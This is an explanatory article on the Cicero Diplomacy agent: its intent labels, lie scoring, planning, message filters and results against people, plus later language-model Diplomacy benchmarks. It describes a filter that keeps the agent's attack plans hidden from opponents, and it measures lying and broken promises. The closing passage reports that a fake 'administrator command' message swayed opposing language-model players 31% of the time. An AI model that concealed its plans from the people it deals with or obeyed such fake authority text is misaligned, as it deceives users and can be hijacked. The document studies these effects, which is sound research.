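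Labelling has since become easier. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label messages for eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments and apologies. On a sample of 128 messages, the labels agreed moderately well with experts' labels, and better than crowd workers' labels did. Talk about moves correlated most strongly with supply centres gained that year, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. This gives some support to Cicero's focus on moves, although players who are doing well may have more moves to discuss. A planner would still need a way to choose among the tactics.

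General-purpose language models can work without labels. *Democratizing Diplomacy* instructs a model to write down its intents after each round of negotiation, including what it has agreed to do and whether it plans to do it.

### Labelling the old messages

The human records contained messages and orders but not the plans behind them. The orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn would have been misleading labels for a message if the sender was lying or if the players changed their plans later in the conversation.

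In one of the team's examples, England offers to support the French unit in Belgium with its fleet in the North Sea. France replies that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The final orders match the end of the conversation but not England's opening offer, which was to help the unit stay in Belgium.

The team instead trained a second network, the intent model, to predict orders from the board and the conversation. It could then estimate what the players would have done if they had stopped talking after any given message. The procedure was as follows:

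1. Score every turn in the records for signs of lying, and drop the 5% with the highest scores.
2. Train the intent model on the remaining turns.
3. Take a message from the records and remove everything the players wrote after it.
4. Add two invented messages, one from the sender and one from the recipient, that both read "I've entered those orders."
5. Use the intent model to predict both players' orders. For the sender, it reads all of that player's conversations, but for the recipient it reads only the conversation between the two.
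6. Attach the predicted orders to the message as its intent.

For England's opening offer, this gives the right label: the French unit holds in Belgium and the English fleet supports it.

Meta AI's team used an invented agreement to label old messages because an offer or a question leaves open what the other player will do. They wanted the model to predict what would happen if both players agreed, and a model that imitates human moves tends to act as if a claimed agreement were real. This tendency would be dangerous in a real game. *CICERO* (2022) describes a player who writes "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" when there was no such agreement. People usually write such things only after a real agreement, so the model may leave Paris even if that is a blunder.

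For a similar reason, the model reads only the recipient's conversation with the sender, which makes it predict as though the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

Cicero's labels only had to match what a message proposed, even if the players later did something else. Predicting what players will actually do is harder. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on 20,000 turns of full-press Diplomacy. Adding the negotiation messages left its rate of exact predictions almost unchanged, at 18.2% compared with 18.3% without them. In a related test, messages raised accuracy on other players' orders only from 47.0% to 47.9%.

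### How the lie score works

If the intent model had trained on many broken promises, it might have learned to predict an attack after an offer of support, and so given the offer the wrong label. But nobody had marked the lies in the webDiplomacy records, so the team needed a way to find them automatically.

The team identified likely lies by predicting how the deceived player would react. In an example from *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Austria promises another player support into Kiel in exchange for help in taking Bulgaria, then doesn't give the support. Once everyone's orders are public, the other player is much more likely to write something like "you lied to me last turn". The dialogue model had learned from millions of messages when people write such things, so the team could use it to estimate that probability without any examples labelled as lies.

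If *D*ₜ is the dialogue on turn *t* and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, the lie score is

*L* = max over *i*, *j* of Σ *P*(player *i* sends *m* to player *j* | *s*ₜ₊₁, *D*ₜ),

where the sum runs over a set of accusing messages *m*. Suppose the set contains two messages. After an honest turn, the model might give each one a probability of 0.00001 for some pair of players, for a total of 0.00002. After a broken promise, the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.0005, for a total of 0.0015. These numbers are invented, and only the ranking matters. Because the formula takes the highest total for any pair, one serious betrayal can give a turn a high score even if everyone else was honest. The version of the dialogue model used here had no intents in its input, since the labels did not exist yet.

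The score will miss lies that don't show up in a player's orders. *Should I Trust You?* also lists feigned loyalty, withheld information and false excuses, which need not contradict any order. Missing these does less harm here because the labels concern only moves. The score may also flag an honest player who changed plans too late to tell anyone, but the team had enough data to do without some good examples.

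In 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with people and copies of Cicero, the human players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%. This rate is not directly comparable to the 5% cutoff, which is not an estimate of how often people lie and which Cicero's team used to drop whole turns rather than single messages.

To test the labels, the team manually identified the orders that 194 messages referred to, then checked how often the predicted orders included them.

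| Intent model | Predictions that included the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| With the invented agreement added | 93% |
| With the 5% of turns dropped | 97% |

The full method therefore got about 6 messages wrong, compared with about 45 for the basic version. Removing suspected lies accounts for about 8 of the corrected messages, so the evidence for that step is weaker than for the others. The test also covers only messages that refer to specific orders. A message such as "Lemme think about your idea" still gets a full set of predicted orders as its label, and there is no obvious way to check whether they are right.

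### One position, three plans

The team then trained the dialogue model to predict each message from the situation and the intent labeled for that message. Accurate labels matter because a model is unlikely to learn to use a plan that doesn't help it predict the message.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how the intent affects Cicero's messages in one position near the start of a game, with Cicero playing England. They gave the dialogue model three different plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each one.

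| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without antagonising Russia | Asks for support from Edinburgh to Belgium | Asks for support for the convoy and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
| Convoy an army to Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
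| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium, keeping Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

England sends France a request for help, a neutral question or an offer, depending on what it plans to do about Belgium. The board and the earlier conversation are the same each time, so the differences come from the plan and from random sampling.

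However, the message to Russia is worded the same under the last two plans, even though only one of them includes the hostile move into the Barents Sea. The model does not have to mention that move just because the intent contains it.

### What intents added

The team compared three dialogue models. A plain language model read only the conversation, another also read the state of the game, and Cicero's model read the intent as well. Two expert Diplomacy players picked 126 interesting situations from human games kept out of training. They judged whether each message the models wrote for these situations was consistent with the state of the game and with the agent's plan, and whether it was notably good compared with what an average person would write.

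| Model | Consistent with the state | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the state of the game | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With the state and the intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Both raters had co-written the Cicero paper. They knew that a program had written the messages but not which model had written each one, so they could not favour the model they hoped would win. They chose interesting situations, which may make the results less typical of ordinary play. They rated the messages before any filtering, so Cicero's opponents would not have seen all of the bad ones.

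Information about the board accounts for most of the improvement in consistency with the state. Adding the intent raised that measure by only 4 messages out of 126, which could easily be chance. It raised consistency with the plan by 12 messages, from 105 to 117, which is less likely to be chance. The team designed intents to produce this effect. Quality improved by 10 messages, but that gain is less certain because there were so few situations.

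The plain language model's messages were consistent with the plan 76.2% of the time, although the model was not given the plan. Many of the messages were probably too vague to contradict it. If so, consistency alone overstates how well the messages reflect the plan.

The team also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. On human messages it fell from 8.02 for the plain model to 7.94 with the state of the game and 7.70 with the intent. Some improvement was to be expected, because the team had derived each intent label partly from the message the model had to predict, but the result does show that the model used the labels.

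It is less clear how much intents helped Cicero win. In simulated games against six agents that imitated human play, Cicero averaged 32.0%, while a version with no intents and no message filters averaged 35.5%. The team attributed this to the imitation agents responding to the number of messages rather than their content. In human games, people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the imitation agents treated a talkative player as a friend, and the version without filters benefited because it sent more messages. Against six copies of Cicero, which were harder to exploit this way, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an average player's share.

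Games against people would be a better test, but the team did not run any without intents. In a Reddit question session in December 2022, a team member posting as MetaAI_Official called intents "critical to this research". The team member said a model without them would probably have frustrated people, who would soon have recognised it as an AI and stopped cooperating.

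## Choosing a move and a message in one turn

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of how a single message can change Cicero's plans. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would do better to stop. It has just proposed a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. England has a fleet in the English Channel, while France has a fleet within reach of Edinburgh and armies in Kiel and Holland. Cicero's next step depends on England's reply.

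| England's reply | Result of planning | Cicero's new plan |
|---|---|---|
| It will leave the Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England will retreat to the North Sea 85% of the time | Withdraw the fleet as agreed and start moving armies away from the coast |
| It can't trust France after fighting all game | England will attack about 90% of the time | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast to defend |
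| It will leave the Channel if the French armies leave Kiel and Holland | Leaving both places would make France too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

In the first and third replies, England is friendly and offers to leave the Channel. But the third is an attempt to take advantage of France, and it would have worked on a program that accepted proposals just because they were friendly.

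### How a reply changes the predictions

In a live game, the anchor policy comes from a network that takes Cicero's conversations into account, so each new message changes the anchor. If England agrees to leave the Channel, for instance, the network assigns a higher probability to England moving out.

On its own, this network is easily misled by a false claim of agreement, like the one about the unit in Paris. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives an example in which Cicero plays England and the network assigns a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the probability of a convoy to Belgium rises to 85%. Meta AI (2022) presents planning as the remedy, because planning weighs what the conversation suggests against what each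 player stands to gain.

Cicero has no separate test for whether an incoming message is true. It relies on piKL to discount promises that would be costly to keep. Suppose that after England's promise the anchor gives a retreat a probability of 90% and an attack 10%. Cicero's planner draws λ, which sets how closely a player follows the anchor, from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. If these values are equally likely and the expected scores stay fixed, the prediction depends on England's incentives as follows:

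| Effect of attacking on England's expected score | Predicted chance of a retreat |
|---|---|
| Two percentage points lower | 96% |
| No difference | 90% |
| Two percentage points higher | 53% |

The last figure is an average over very different kinds of player. England keeps its word 89% of the time when λ is 0.3 and almost never when λ is 0.001.

To keep planning manageable, Cicero compares a limited list of moves for each player. It samples 30 sets of orders from the anchor and adds up to 30 from the policy it learned in self-play, which may include strong moves that people rarely find. It then keeps the 35 sets that are most likely under the anchor.

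Cicero then runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, because each of them knows only its own conversations. In the truce example, Russia can't see that France has invited England to turn on it. If the planner used all of Cicero's conversations in a single calculation for all seven players, it would predict that Russia was preparing for an attack it had no reason to expect.

In the calculation for England, the anchor reflects what France and England have said to each other. On each iteration, the program samples orders for these two players and takes orders for the other five from the self-play policy. The value function then rates the resulting position, one turn later. After the last iteration, the program has a probability for each of England's likely moves.

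### Choosing Cicero's own orders

Predicting each of the other six players' orders separately ignores any deals those players have made with one another. To account for such deals, the program samples 1,000 combinations of the six players' orders and weights them much as it did in training, this time using the joint policy from self-play.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Russia attacks a French province and a 50% chance that Germany supports the attack. If they acted independently, France would face a supported attack 25% of the time, but the weights might raise this to 45%. A single French unit can't withstand a supported attack, so the difference could determine whether France needs to keep a second unit back to support the first.

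Cicero then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × log τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is its expected score against the weighted combinations and τ(*a*) is the action's probability under the anchor. If the anchor rates one action ten times as likely as another, that is worth only 0.7 percentage points of expected score. Cicero therefore prefers moves that fit its conversations when the alternatives are about equally good, but it departs from them for a modest gain.

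This also limits the damage from Russia's false thanks. Suppose that after the message, the convoy to Norway has a probability of 5% and the convoy to Belgium 85%. The second term then favours Belgium by 0.003 × log 17, or about 0.85 percentage points. Cicero will still go to Norway if it expects to score at least that much more there. A false message could still tip a close decision or distort Cicero's prediction of what the sender will do, so the team's claim that planning eliminates the weakness is a little too strong.

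The team measured how much conversation changed Cicero's orders in its league games. They counted the supports that Cicero gave to or received from other players, including only those where the supported move took place. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 of these per game, compared with about 2.1 for the orders it would have given before any talk that turn. Both counts used the same orders from the other players, and those orders already reflected their talks with Cicero, so the comparison favours the final orders. Human players averaged 3.5, so Cicero still coordinated less than people did.

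### Choosing what to propose

Cicero's own part of the intent is the action it has just chosen. For the listener's part, it looks for a move that the listener might plausibly make and that would help Cicero.

A move for the listener counts as plausible only if two models each give it at least a tenth of the probability they give their own top move. The first is the planner's prediction of what the listener will do, which includes both moves that fit the conversation and moves that would benefit the listener. The second is an imitation model that predicts which moves a person's next message would propose. Cicero then picks the plausible move that gives Cicero the highest expected score, assuming it carries out its own plan.

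Here is how this might work with England, using invented numbers:

| England's move | Probability from the planner | Probability from the imitation model | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat and hold | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Stay in the Channel | 25% | 30% | 17% |
| Retreat and attack Russia | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Retreat and abandon London | 1% | 1% | 30% |

The cutoffs are 6% for the planner and 5% for the imitation model. Abandoning London would be best for France, but it falls below both. Cicero therefore proposes an attack on Russia, even though England is more likely to retreat and hold. If no move meets both cutoffs, Cicero uses the imitation model's top choice.

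The planner's test removes proposals that the listener has little reason to accept. The imitation model's test removes proposals that people rarely make, because the dialogue model has seen few examples of them in its training data.

The imitation model, rather than the planner, chooses the intent's moves for later turns, given the plans for the current turn. The team did this to save time, and because the position a turn later is too uncertain for careful planning to help much.

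This means Cicero can talk about next year without having planned for it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Later agents have tried to track relationships explicitly. *Democratizing Diplomacy* has language models keep a private diary and label every other power on a scale from enemy to ally.

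### When to write

A separate network, trained on human games, predicts whether a player would send another message to a given recipient. The team tuned it on 59 situations in which Cicero might reply, and its predictions matched the annotators' judgement in 92% of them. But players with the top 5% of ratings sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as average, so a model of typical behaviour would miss chances to cooperate. To correct for this, the team added rules that made Cicero try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years. After that, it contacted any player whose help its plan involved.

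Generating a message took 10 to 30 seconds, a long time in a five-minute negotiation. The team gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used a seventh to update Cicero's orders. A new message from England restarted work on the reply to England, but a message from Italy did not, because constant interruptions would have kept Cicero from finishing a reply. A message to England could therefore rely on slightly outdated information about Italy.

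As a shortcut in these fast games, Cicero also reused its intents when it sent several messages without receiving any, instead of recomputing them after every message.

### Filtering out nonsense

Even with a sound plan, the dialogue model often writes messages that make no sense in the position. In *AutoReply*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) had experienced players check 5,885 messages that a related Diplomacy model wrote while playing against itself. The players marked 12% as nonsense. Most such messages look fine to anyone who doesn't check the board. In one, Germany planned to move a fleet to Helgoland Bight to take Belgium, but that move doesn't help take Belgium. In another, Russia told Italy that it should have taken Marseilles, which Italy already held.

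Cicero's main defence was a set of 16 classifiers, networks that estimate whether a message is nonsense. To train them, the team needed many examples of plausible mistakes, so they generated false messages and taught each classifier to tell some kind of false message from what people had really written. They made these in several ways:

- replacing the name of a country or place with another, such as Paris with Picardy;
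- removing one to three messages from the conversation, so that a real reply no longer followed from it;
- hiding half the words of a message and having a model fill them in without seeing the board or the conversation;
- having a weak model finish a sentence that gave a reason, such as one that began "I moved to the English Channel because...".

The third method produced fluent messages with wrong details, and most of the classifiers were trained on these messages. Others specialised in numbers or in words such as "can't". Cicero discarded a message if any of the 16 classifiers gave it a score above that classifier's own threshold.

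The team tuned the thresholds on 1,448 messages that experts had labelled, 348 of them as nonsense. With the final settings, the classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense and rejected 63% of all messages, so it would take about 2.7 drafts on average (1/0.37) to get one accepted. On a separate evaluation set, they caught 83% of the nonsense, or about 80 of 96 nonsense messages. In the league games, they rejected 53% of drafts, so each accepted message took about 2.1 drafts on average.

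The filter also threw away many good messages. It rejected about 915 messages in the tuning set, including about 314 nonsensical ones and around 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. Nonsense fell from 24% of the drafts to about 6% of the messages that passed. The filtering was probably worthwhile, because discarding a draft wastes a few seconds, while sending nonsense can lose Cicero an ally. But it also means that Cicero sends fewer messages and sometimes doesn't reply when a player expects an answer.

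Catching nonsense without losing good messages is hard. Shi and colleagues tried using the dialogue model to find its own mistakes, much as Cicero's team had used one to find lies. If a message makes no sense, the model should give a higher probability to a reply such as "I don't understand your message". An automatic search found 2,805 such replies, including accusations of repeatedly refreshing the page. Together these caught 51% of the nonsense in a test set, and 29% of the messages they flagged were nonsense. A conventional classifier caught 73%, but only 25% of the messages it flagged were nonsense.

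### Checking a message against the plan

A message can make sense and still contradict the intent. For example, Cicero might plan to withdraw its fleet but write that the fleet will stay. To catch such cases, a second filter uses a model that predicts orders from conversations. It compares the probability of Cicero's planned action before and after the draft message, and rejects the draft if the probability falls by more than 0.005. A message that lowered the probability of the withdrawal from 0.62 to 0.60 would be rejected.

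In a test on 1,013 messages from games against people, this filter caught 13 of the 20 messages that contained a mismatch, or 65%. With so few mismatches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The filter also rejected about 240 of the other messages (24%), roughly 18 for every mismatch it caught. In the league games it rejected 19% of drafts.

An expert who reviewed five self-play games found that most of the messages the filter rejected did not clearly contradict the plan. The expert still thought the filter improved the dialogue, because many of those messages were badly written or "generic waffle". The filter may therefore have been more useful, as a check on vague writing, than these detection figures suggest.

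### Keeping plans from an opponent

Fitting messages to the plan creates a different problem when the plan is hostile. After England refuses the truce, Cicero plans to attack Edinburgh, and a message that reflects this plan too closely would reveal what England needs to defend. People rarely announce such attacks to the victim, so hostile intents were also unlike the examples the dialogue model had learned from.

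A third filter therefore estimates how each draft would affect Cicero's score. The program samples eight drafts, adds each one separately to the conversation, and reruns piKL to predict how the listener would respond. It then calculates the expected score of Cicero's planned action against that response.

Suppose Cicero's expected score is 23% if its attack on Edinburgh succeeds and 13% if England defends. England might defend 80% of the time after a draft message that mentions Edinburgh, but only 40% after a draft with a question about Russia. Cicero's expected score would then be 15% with the first message and 19% with the second.

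The filter acts only if the best and worst of the eight drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of at least 1.1. It then discards the worst three and chooses at random from the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. They wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much, so they did not send the top-rated draft every time.

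Experts compared messages the filter had accepted with messages it had rejected in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. The experts judged the messages rather than the results of sending them, so the test doesn't show how many points the filter added to Cicero's score.

This filter is the closest Cicero comes to choosing words for their effect on people. The dialogue model never learned which messages win games, but during play the filter discards messages that it estimates would lead the listener to act in ways that hurt Cicero. The estimate uses piKL, which predicts that a listener will refuse to make an obviously bad move, so asking for one does little to raise a draft's score.

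### Signs of failure

The filters did not catch every contradiction. In a test game in which Cicero played Austria, it asked Italy to move an army to Venice, then later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". When Italy, played by a member of the team, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea, Cicero replied that in that case all was well. A complaint like Italy's is the clearest sign of a contradiction, but it comes only after the other player has noticed. To find contradictions earlier, an evaluator has to compare each message with the whole conversation, since either message can look reasonable alone.

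Counting errors are easier to check, because a reader can count the pieces on the board. The dialogue model tended to be off by one or two when it counted armies or territories, and few messages in the training data contained numbers it could learn from. One of the 16 classifiers was trained specifically on false messages about numbers, and it flagged about 5% of drafts in the league games.

Leaked attack plans are harder to recognise, because the message is true and makes sense. A likely sign is that the opponent defends exactly the place Cicero mentioned, but one successful defence is weak evidence because a good player might have guessed the target. The planner's predictions offer a more direct check. If adding a draft to the conversation sharply raises the predicted chance of a defence, the draft has probably revealed something about the plan.

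The dialogue model sometimes invented a personal life or a fault with the website, because the online players in its training data also discussed their time zones, earlier games and internet connections. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases associated with these inventions. They also blocked insults, which were rare. The filters for offensive or rude language stopped only four of 1,330 drafts sampled from Cicero's first 15 league games.

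Filtering favors bland messages because a classifier is more likely to find a mistake in a detailed plan than in "Ok". The team therefore measured whether the surviving messages were shorter and less specific. With the final settings, the nonsense filter reduced the median length by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. It seems to have kept most detailed messages, although length is only a rough measure of content.

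The dialogue model also imitates its own earlier messages, so one dull message makes another more likely. A run of very short replies to the same player is a sign of this feedback loop. To break the loop, Cicero discarded any draft of fewer than 20 characters if it had not yet written to that player that turn, or if its last message to them that turn was also under 20 characters. This rule stopped 10% of the sampled drafts, and a rule against exact repetition stopped nearly 4%.

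There is some evidence that bland messages hurt players' results as well as their style. Li and colleagues trained models to predict from human players' messages whether they would gain supply centres. The models were right about 61% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, and in the most accurate one, talk about specific moves was again the best predictor of success. The researchers suggest that detailed plans are convincing because they take effort and reveal something about the sender's position. But the predictions don't show that such talk causes the gains, and detail alone does not make a message persuasive. In later games against Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people to change their moves.

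## Measuring how well the agent plays

The main evidence that Cicero plays well comes from 40 games it played in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The games took place on webDiplomacy.net, the site that supplied its training data. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%.

Cicero scored 25.8%, which is 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player gets. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it scored more than double the human average, but that comparison slightly overstates how well it played, because Cicero's high score lowered its opponents' average. Once Cicero had 25.8%, its six opponents had to average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%.

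Luck probably doesn't explain the result, although scores vary a lot from game to game. Diplodocus's average over 50 games had a standard error of 4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points for a single game. If Cicero's scores varied as much, the standard error of its average over 40 games would be about 4.5 points. That would put its average 2.6 standard errors above 14.3%, and its true average against these opponents could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%.

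Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The second ranking is more informative, since a mediocre player can easily average a score of 30% over two games.

Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Each could play up to six games, and only their best three counted, which favours people who play often. Someone who scores 0%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 50% averages 22.5% but is ranked on 40%, while someone who plays only three games is ranked on all of them. Only six of the 21 played five games or more, so the tournament win is weaker evidence than the league average.

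### Five-minute turns and hidden identities

League players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, or less than a minute for each of their six possible partners. Cicero could write to all six at once, but it sent fewer messages than it received, about 132 per game compared with about 160.

The time limit may have helped Cicero more by hiding its mistakes. Some of its messages contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that people overlooked these errors because they were in a hurry and sometimes make similar ones themselves. They suggest that formats with longer negotiation would be harder for an agent. Li and colleagues write that a round can last one to three days in games played by mail or on slower websites. An opponent with that much time could reread the conversation before trusting Cicero. Long-term relationships would probably matter more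 too, and Cicero doesn't plan its messages around them.

The players also had no particular reason to look for a machine. The website tells users that it has taken part in AI research, but nobody told the players that a program was in their games until the study was over. No message during the games indicated that anyone thought Cicero was a program, and only one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. But Cicero passed as human among busy people who weren't trying to detect a program, which is easier than passing among people who are.

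Players couldn't see each other's usernames during a game either. The 82 opponents filled 240 seats, so each met Cicero about three times on average, but they couldn't recognise it from one game to the next. They therefore couldn't hold a grudge against it or practise against its habits. Such practice might have helped them, as it helped the program that learned to exploit DORA.

### Whether talk or tactics won

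Cicero's league score doesn't show whether it won games through persuasive messages, strong moves or both. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two experiments to try to separate these effects.

In the first experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other, and only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. In 60 games, those three wrote as usual. In another 60, only the parts of their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

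The copies' messages did not significantly affect how many supply centres they held at the end. Restricted messages did best, adding 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres.

Talk may matter less among copies of Cicero than among people. The copies share a policy, so each can predict the others fairly well without asking. A person's plans are harder to guess, so Cicero could learn more about them from a conversation.

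The second experiment put people and copies of Cicero in the same games. Players recruited from Diplomacy forums filled 69 seats over 24 games, and Cicero filled the other 99. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and a typical game had 14 turns in which units could move. The researchers told the players beforehand that they would face a computer, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours.

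Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 59% of the seats, so one of them would have won about 14 games by chance. Supply centres give a clearer comparison. Cicero finished with 6.0 centres and people with 3.3, averaged over the seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people 1.0, and almost disappeared for Italy. People played some countries only a few times, so the figures for single countries are uncertain.

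Another problem with treating these results as proof of superhuman strategy is that copies of one program outnumbered the people in most games. DORA's results showed how badly an outsider can do among copies that share conventions, and Cicero's copies might likewise have cooperated more easily with each other than with people. The 2022 league doesn't have this problem because a single Cicero played among six people.

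### Comparing messages with moves

To measure persuasion and broken promises, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their intended orders before each negotiation and recorded Cicero's intents. A parser then turned each message into an abstract meaning representation, a structured record of who would do what. Training on annotated Diplomacy messages raised the parser's agreement with human annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 on a 100-point scale.

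Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, but England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany agrees. If Germany's final orders include the move to Sweden, the method counts England's suggestion as successful persuasion. If Germany attacks England in Norway instead, the method counts this as a broken commitment. The method cannot distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of mind that Germany forgot to mention.

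People also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. The results were as follows:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Sender called it a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Broken commitments | Success of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 5.3% | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
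| Cicero to person | 6,960 | – | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The table's rates for admitted lies differ from the paper's, which are 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people. The paper divides both counts by all the messages that people sent, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. The table divides each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient. By this measure, people lied to Cicero about two and a half times as often as to each other, rather than the six times implied by the paper's figures.

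Players suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from other people, yet it broke fewer detectable commitments than they did. Their suspicions were not very accurate. They correctly identified only 5 of the 45 lies that people told each other, and labelling 7.1% of messages as lies at random would have caught about three.

The figures for broken commitments are rough. Experts found 28 deceptive messages in a sample of 4,792. The detector caught 20 of them but also flagged 19 others, so about half its alarms were false. In one case, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if its unit in Serbia lost a fight, and the parser misread this as a promise to move to Serbia. The detector misses false offers of alliance that mention no particular move. The figures support the conclusion that Cicero rarely contradicted its stated moves, but the exact difference between Cicero and people is less certain.

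The persuasion figures are more reliable, since 81% of the cases the program flagged were real and it found 72% of all real cases. Both people and Cicero tried to change someone's move in about 8% of their messages.

Cicero's lower success rate with people could mean that it was less persuasive, but players who thought they were talking to a machine may also have been less willing to change their plans. In a survey with 42 responses, about 29% agreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, and 52% disagreed. For plans with other players, 33% agreed and 31% disagreed. Separating the two explanations would have required telling some players that Cicero's messages came from a person, or that a person's messages came from Cicero.

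### Whether players spotted the machine

After every turn, the researchers scored players' guesses about which opponents were Cicero. They used the F-score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of Cicero copies the player found. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. First-time players reached 0.77, and those who had played with Cicero before scored higher.

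Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such agents may be present. But the score is less impressive than it looks, because so many opponents were copies of Cicero. In a game with three people, each person faces four copies and two other people. A player who labelled all six opponents as Cicero would find every copy and be right two times out of three, which gives an F-score of 0.80.

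The low score after the first turn suggests that players didn't do this from the start. They may have learned to recognise Cicero or become more willing to call anyone a machine. Only 29% of survey responses agreed that the player could identify all the AIs. A better measure would separately count how often players mistook people for Cicero.

Tactics probably contributed more to Cicero's success than persuasion did. Diplodocus had already scored about as high as Cicero in games with people where nobody could talk. But silence might hurt an agent far more when everyone else is making deals, and no experiment has yet measured how much it would hurt Cicero in games with people.

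### General language models at the same board

A general language model can now play without a purpose-built planner or special training if a program describes the board to it in words. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides such a program, called a harness, which works even with fairly small models.

For each unit, the harness lists the neighbouring provinces and the nearest enemies and supply centres. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, it mentions an Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste. The model also receives recent orders, its private diary, its ratings of the other powers and a list of legal moves. It writes messages over several rounds of negotiation, then writes its orders. If it answers too late or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again before making the unit hold.

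This makes the agent much simpler than Cicero but removes some safeguards. The model has no value function to evaluate moves and no filter to compare its messages with its plan. It can look ahead only in its own reasoning.

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score adds the last year the model was still in the game, the number of centres it held, and a bonus for winning early.

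This scoring rewards survival much more than the league's did. If the count of years starts at 1900, France scores 35 for reaching 1925 with ten centres and 26 for reaching it with one. Under the sum-of-squares system, a power with ten centres would have earned 100 times the share of a power with one in the same game. The benchmark's scores therefore can't be compared directly with Cicero's 25.8%.

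Larger models generally did better, though many of the confidence intervals overlapped. The scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, a problem that a purpose-built planner avoids by choosing among legal moves.

The researchers also ran the games without messages for the two strongest models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. In these games, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a statistically significant lead. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. The difference between the two leads may also be noise, since each is based on few games. Still, running the same agents with and without messages is a useful way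 to measure what talk contributes.

The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. With the basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the prompt to demand attacks, telling the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", and holds fell to 24.1%. In another test, the aggressive prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10. A low score with the basic prompt may therefore reflect passive play that a few sentences in the prompt can change.

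Games against weak models can also reward tricks that would fail against people. In one experiment, Mistral-Small played six powers that all regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to make them less hostile. Lying worked 11% of the time, while a message that posed as a binding command from an administrator worked 31% of the time. Most human players would presumably not take such a message seriously.

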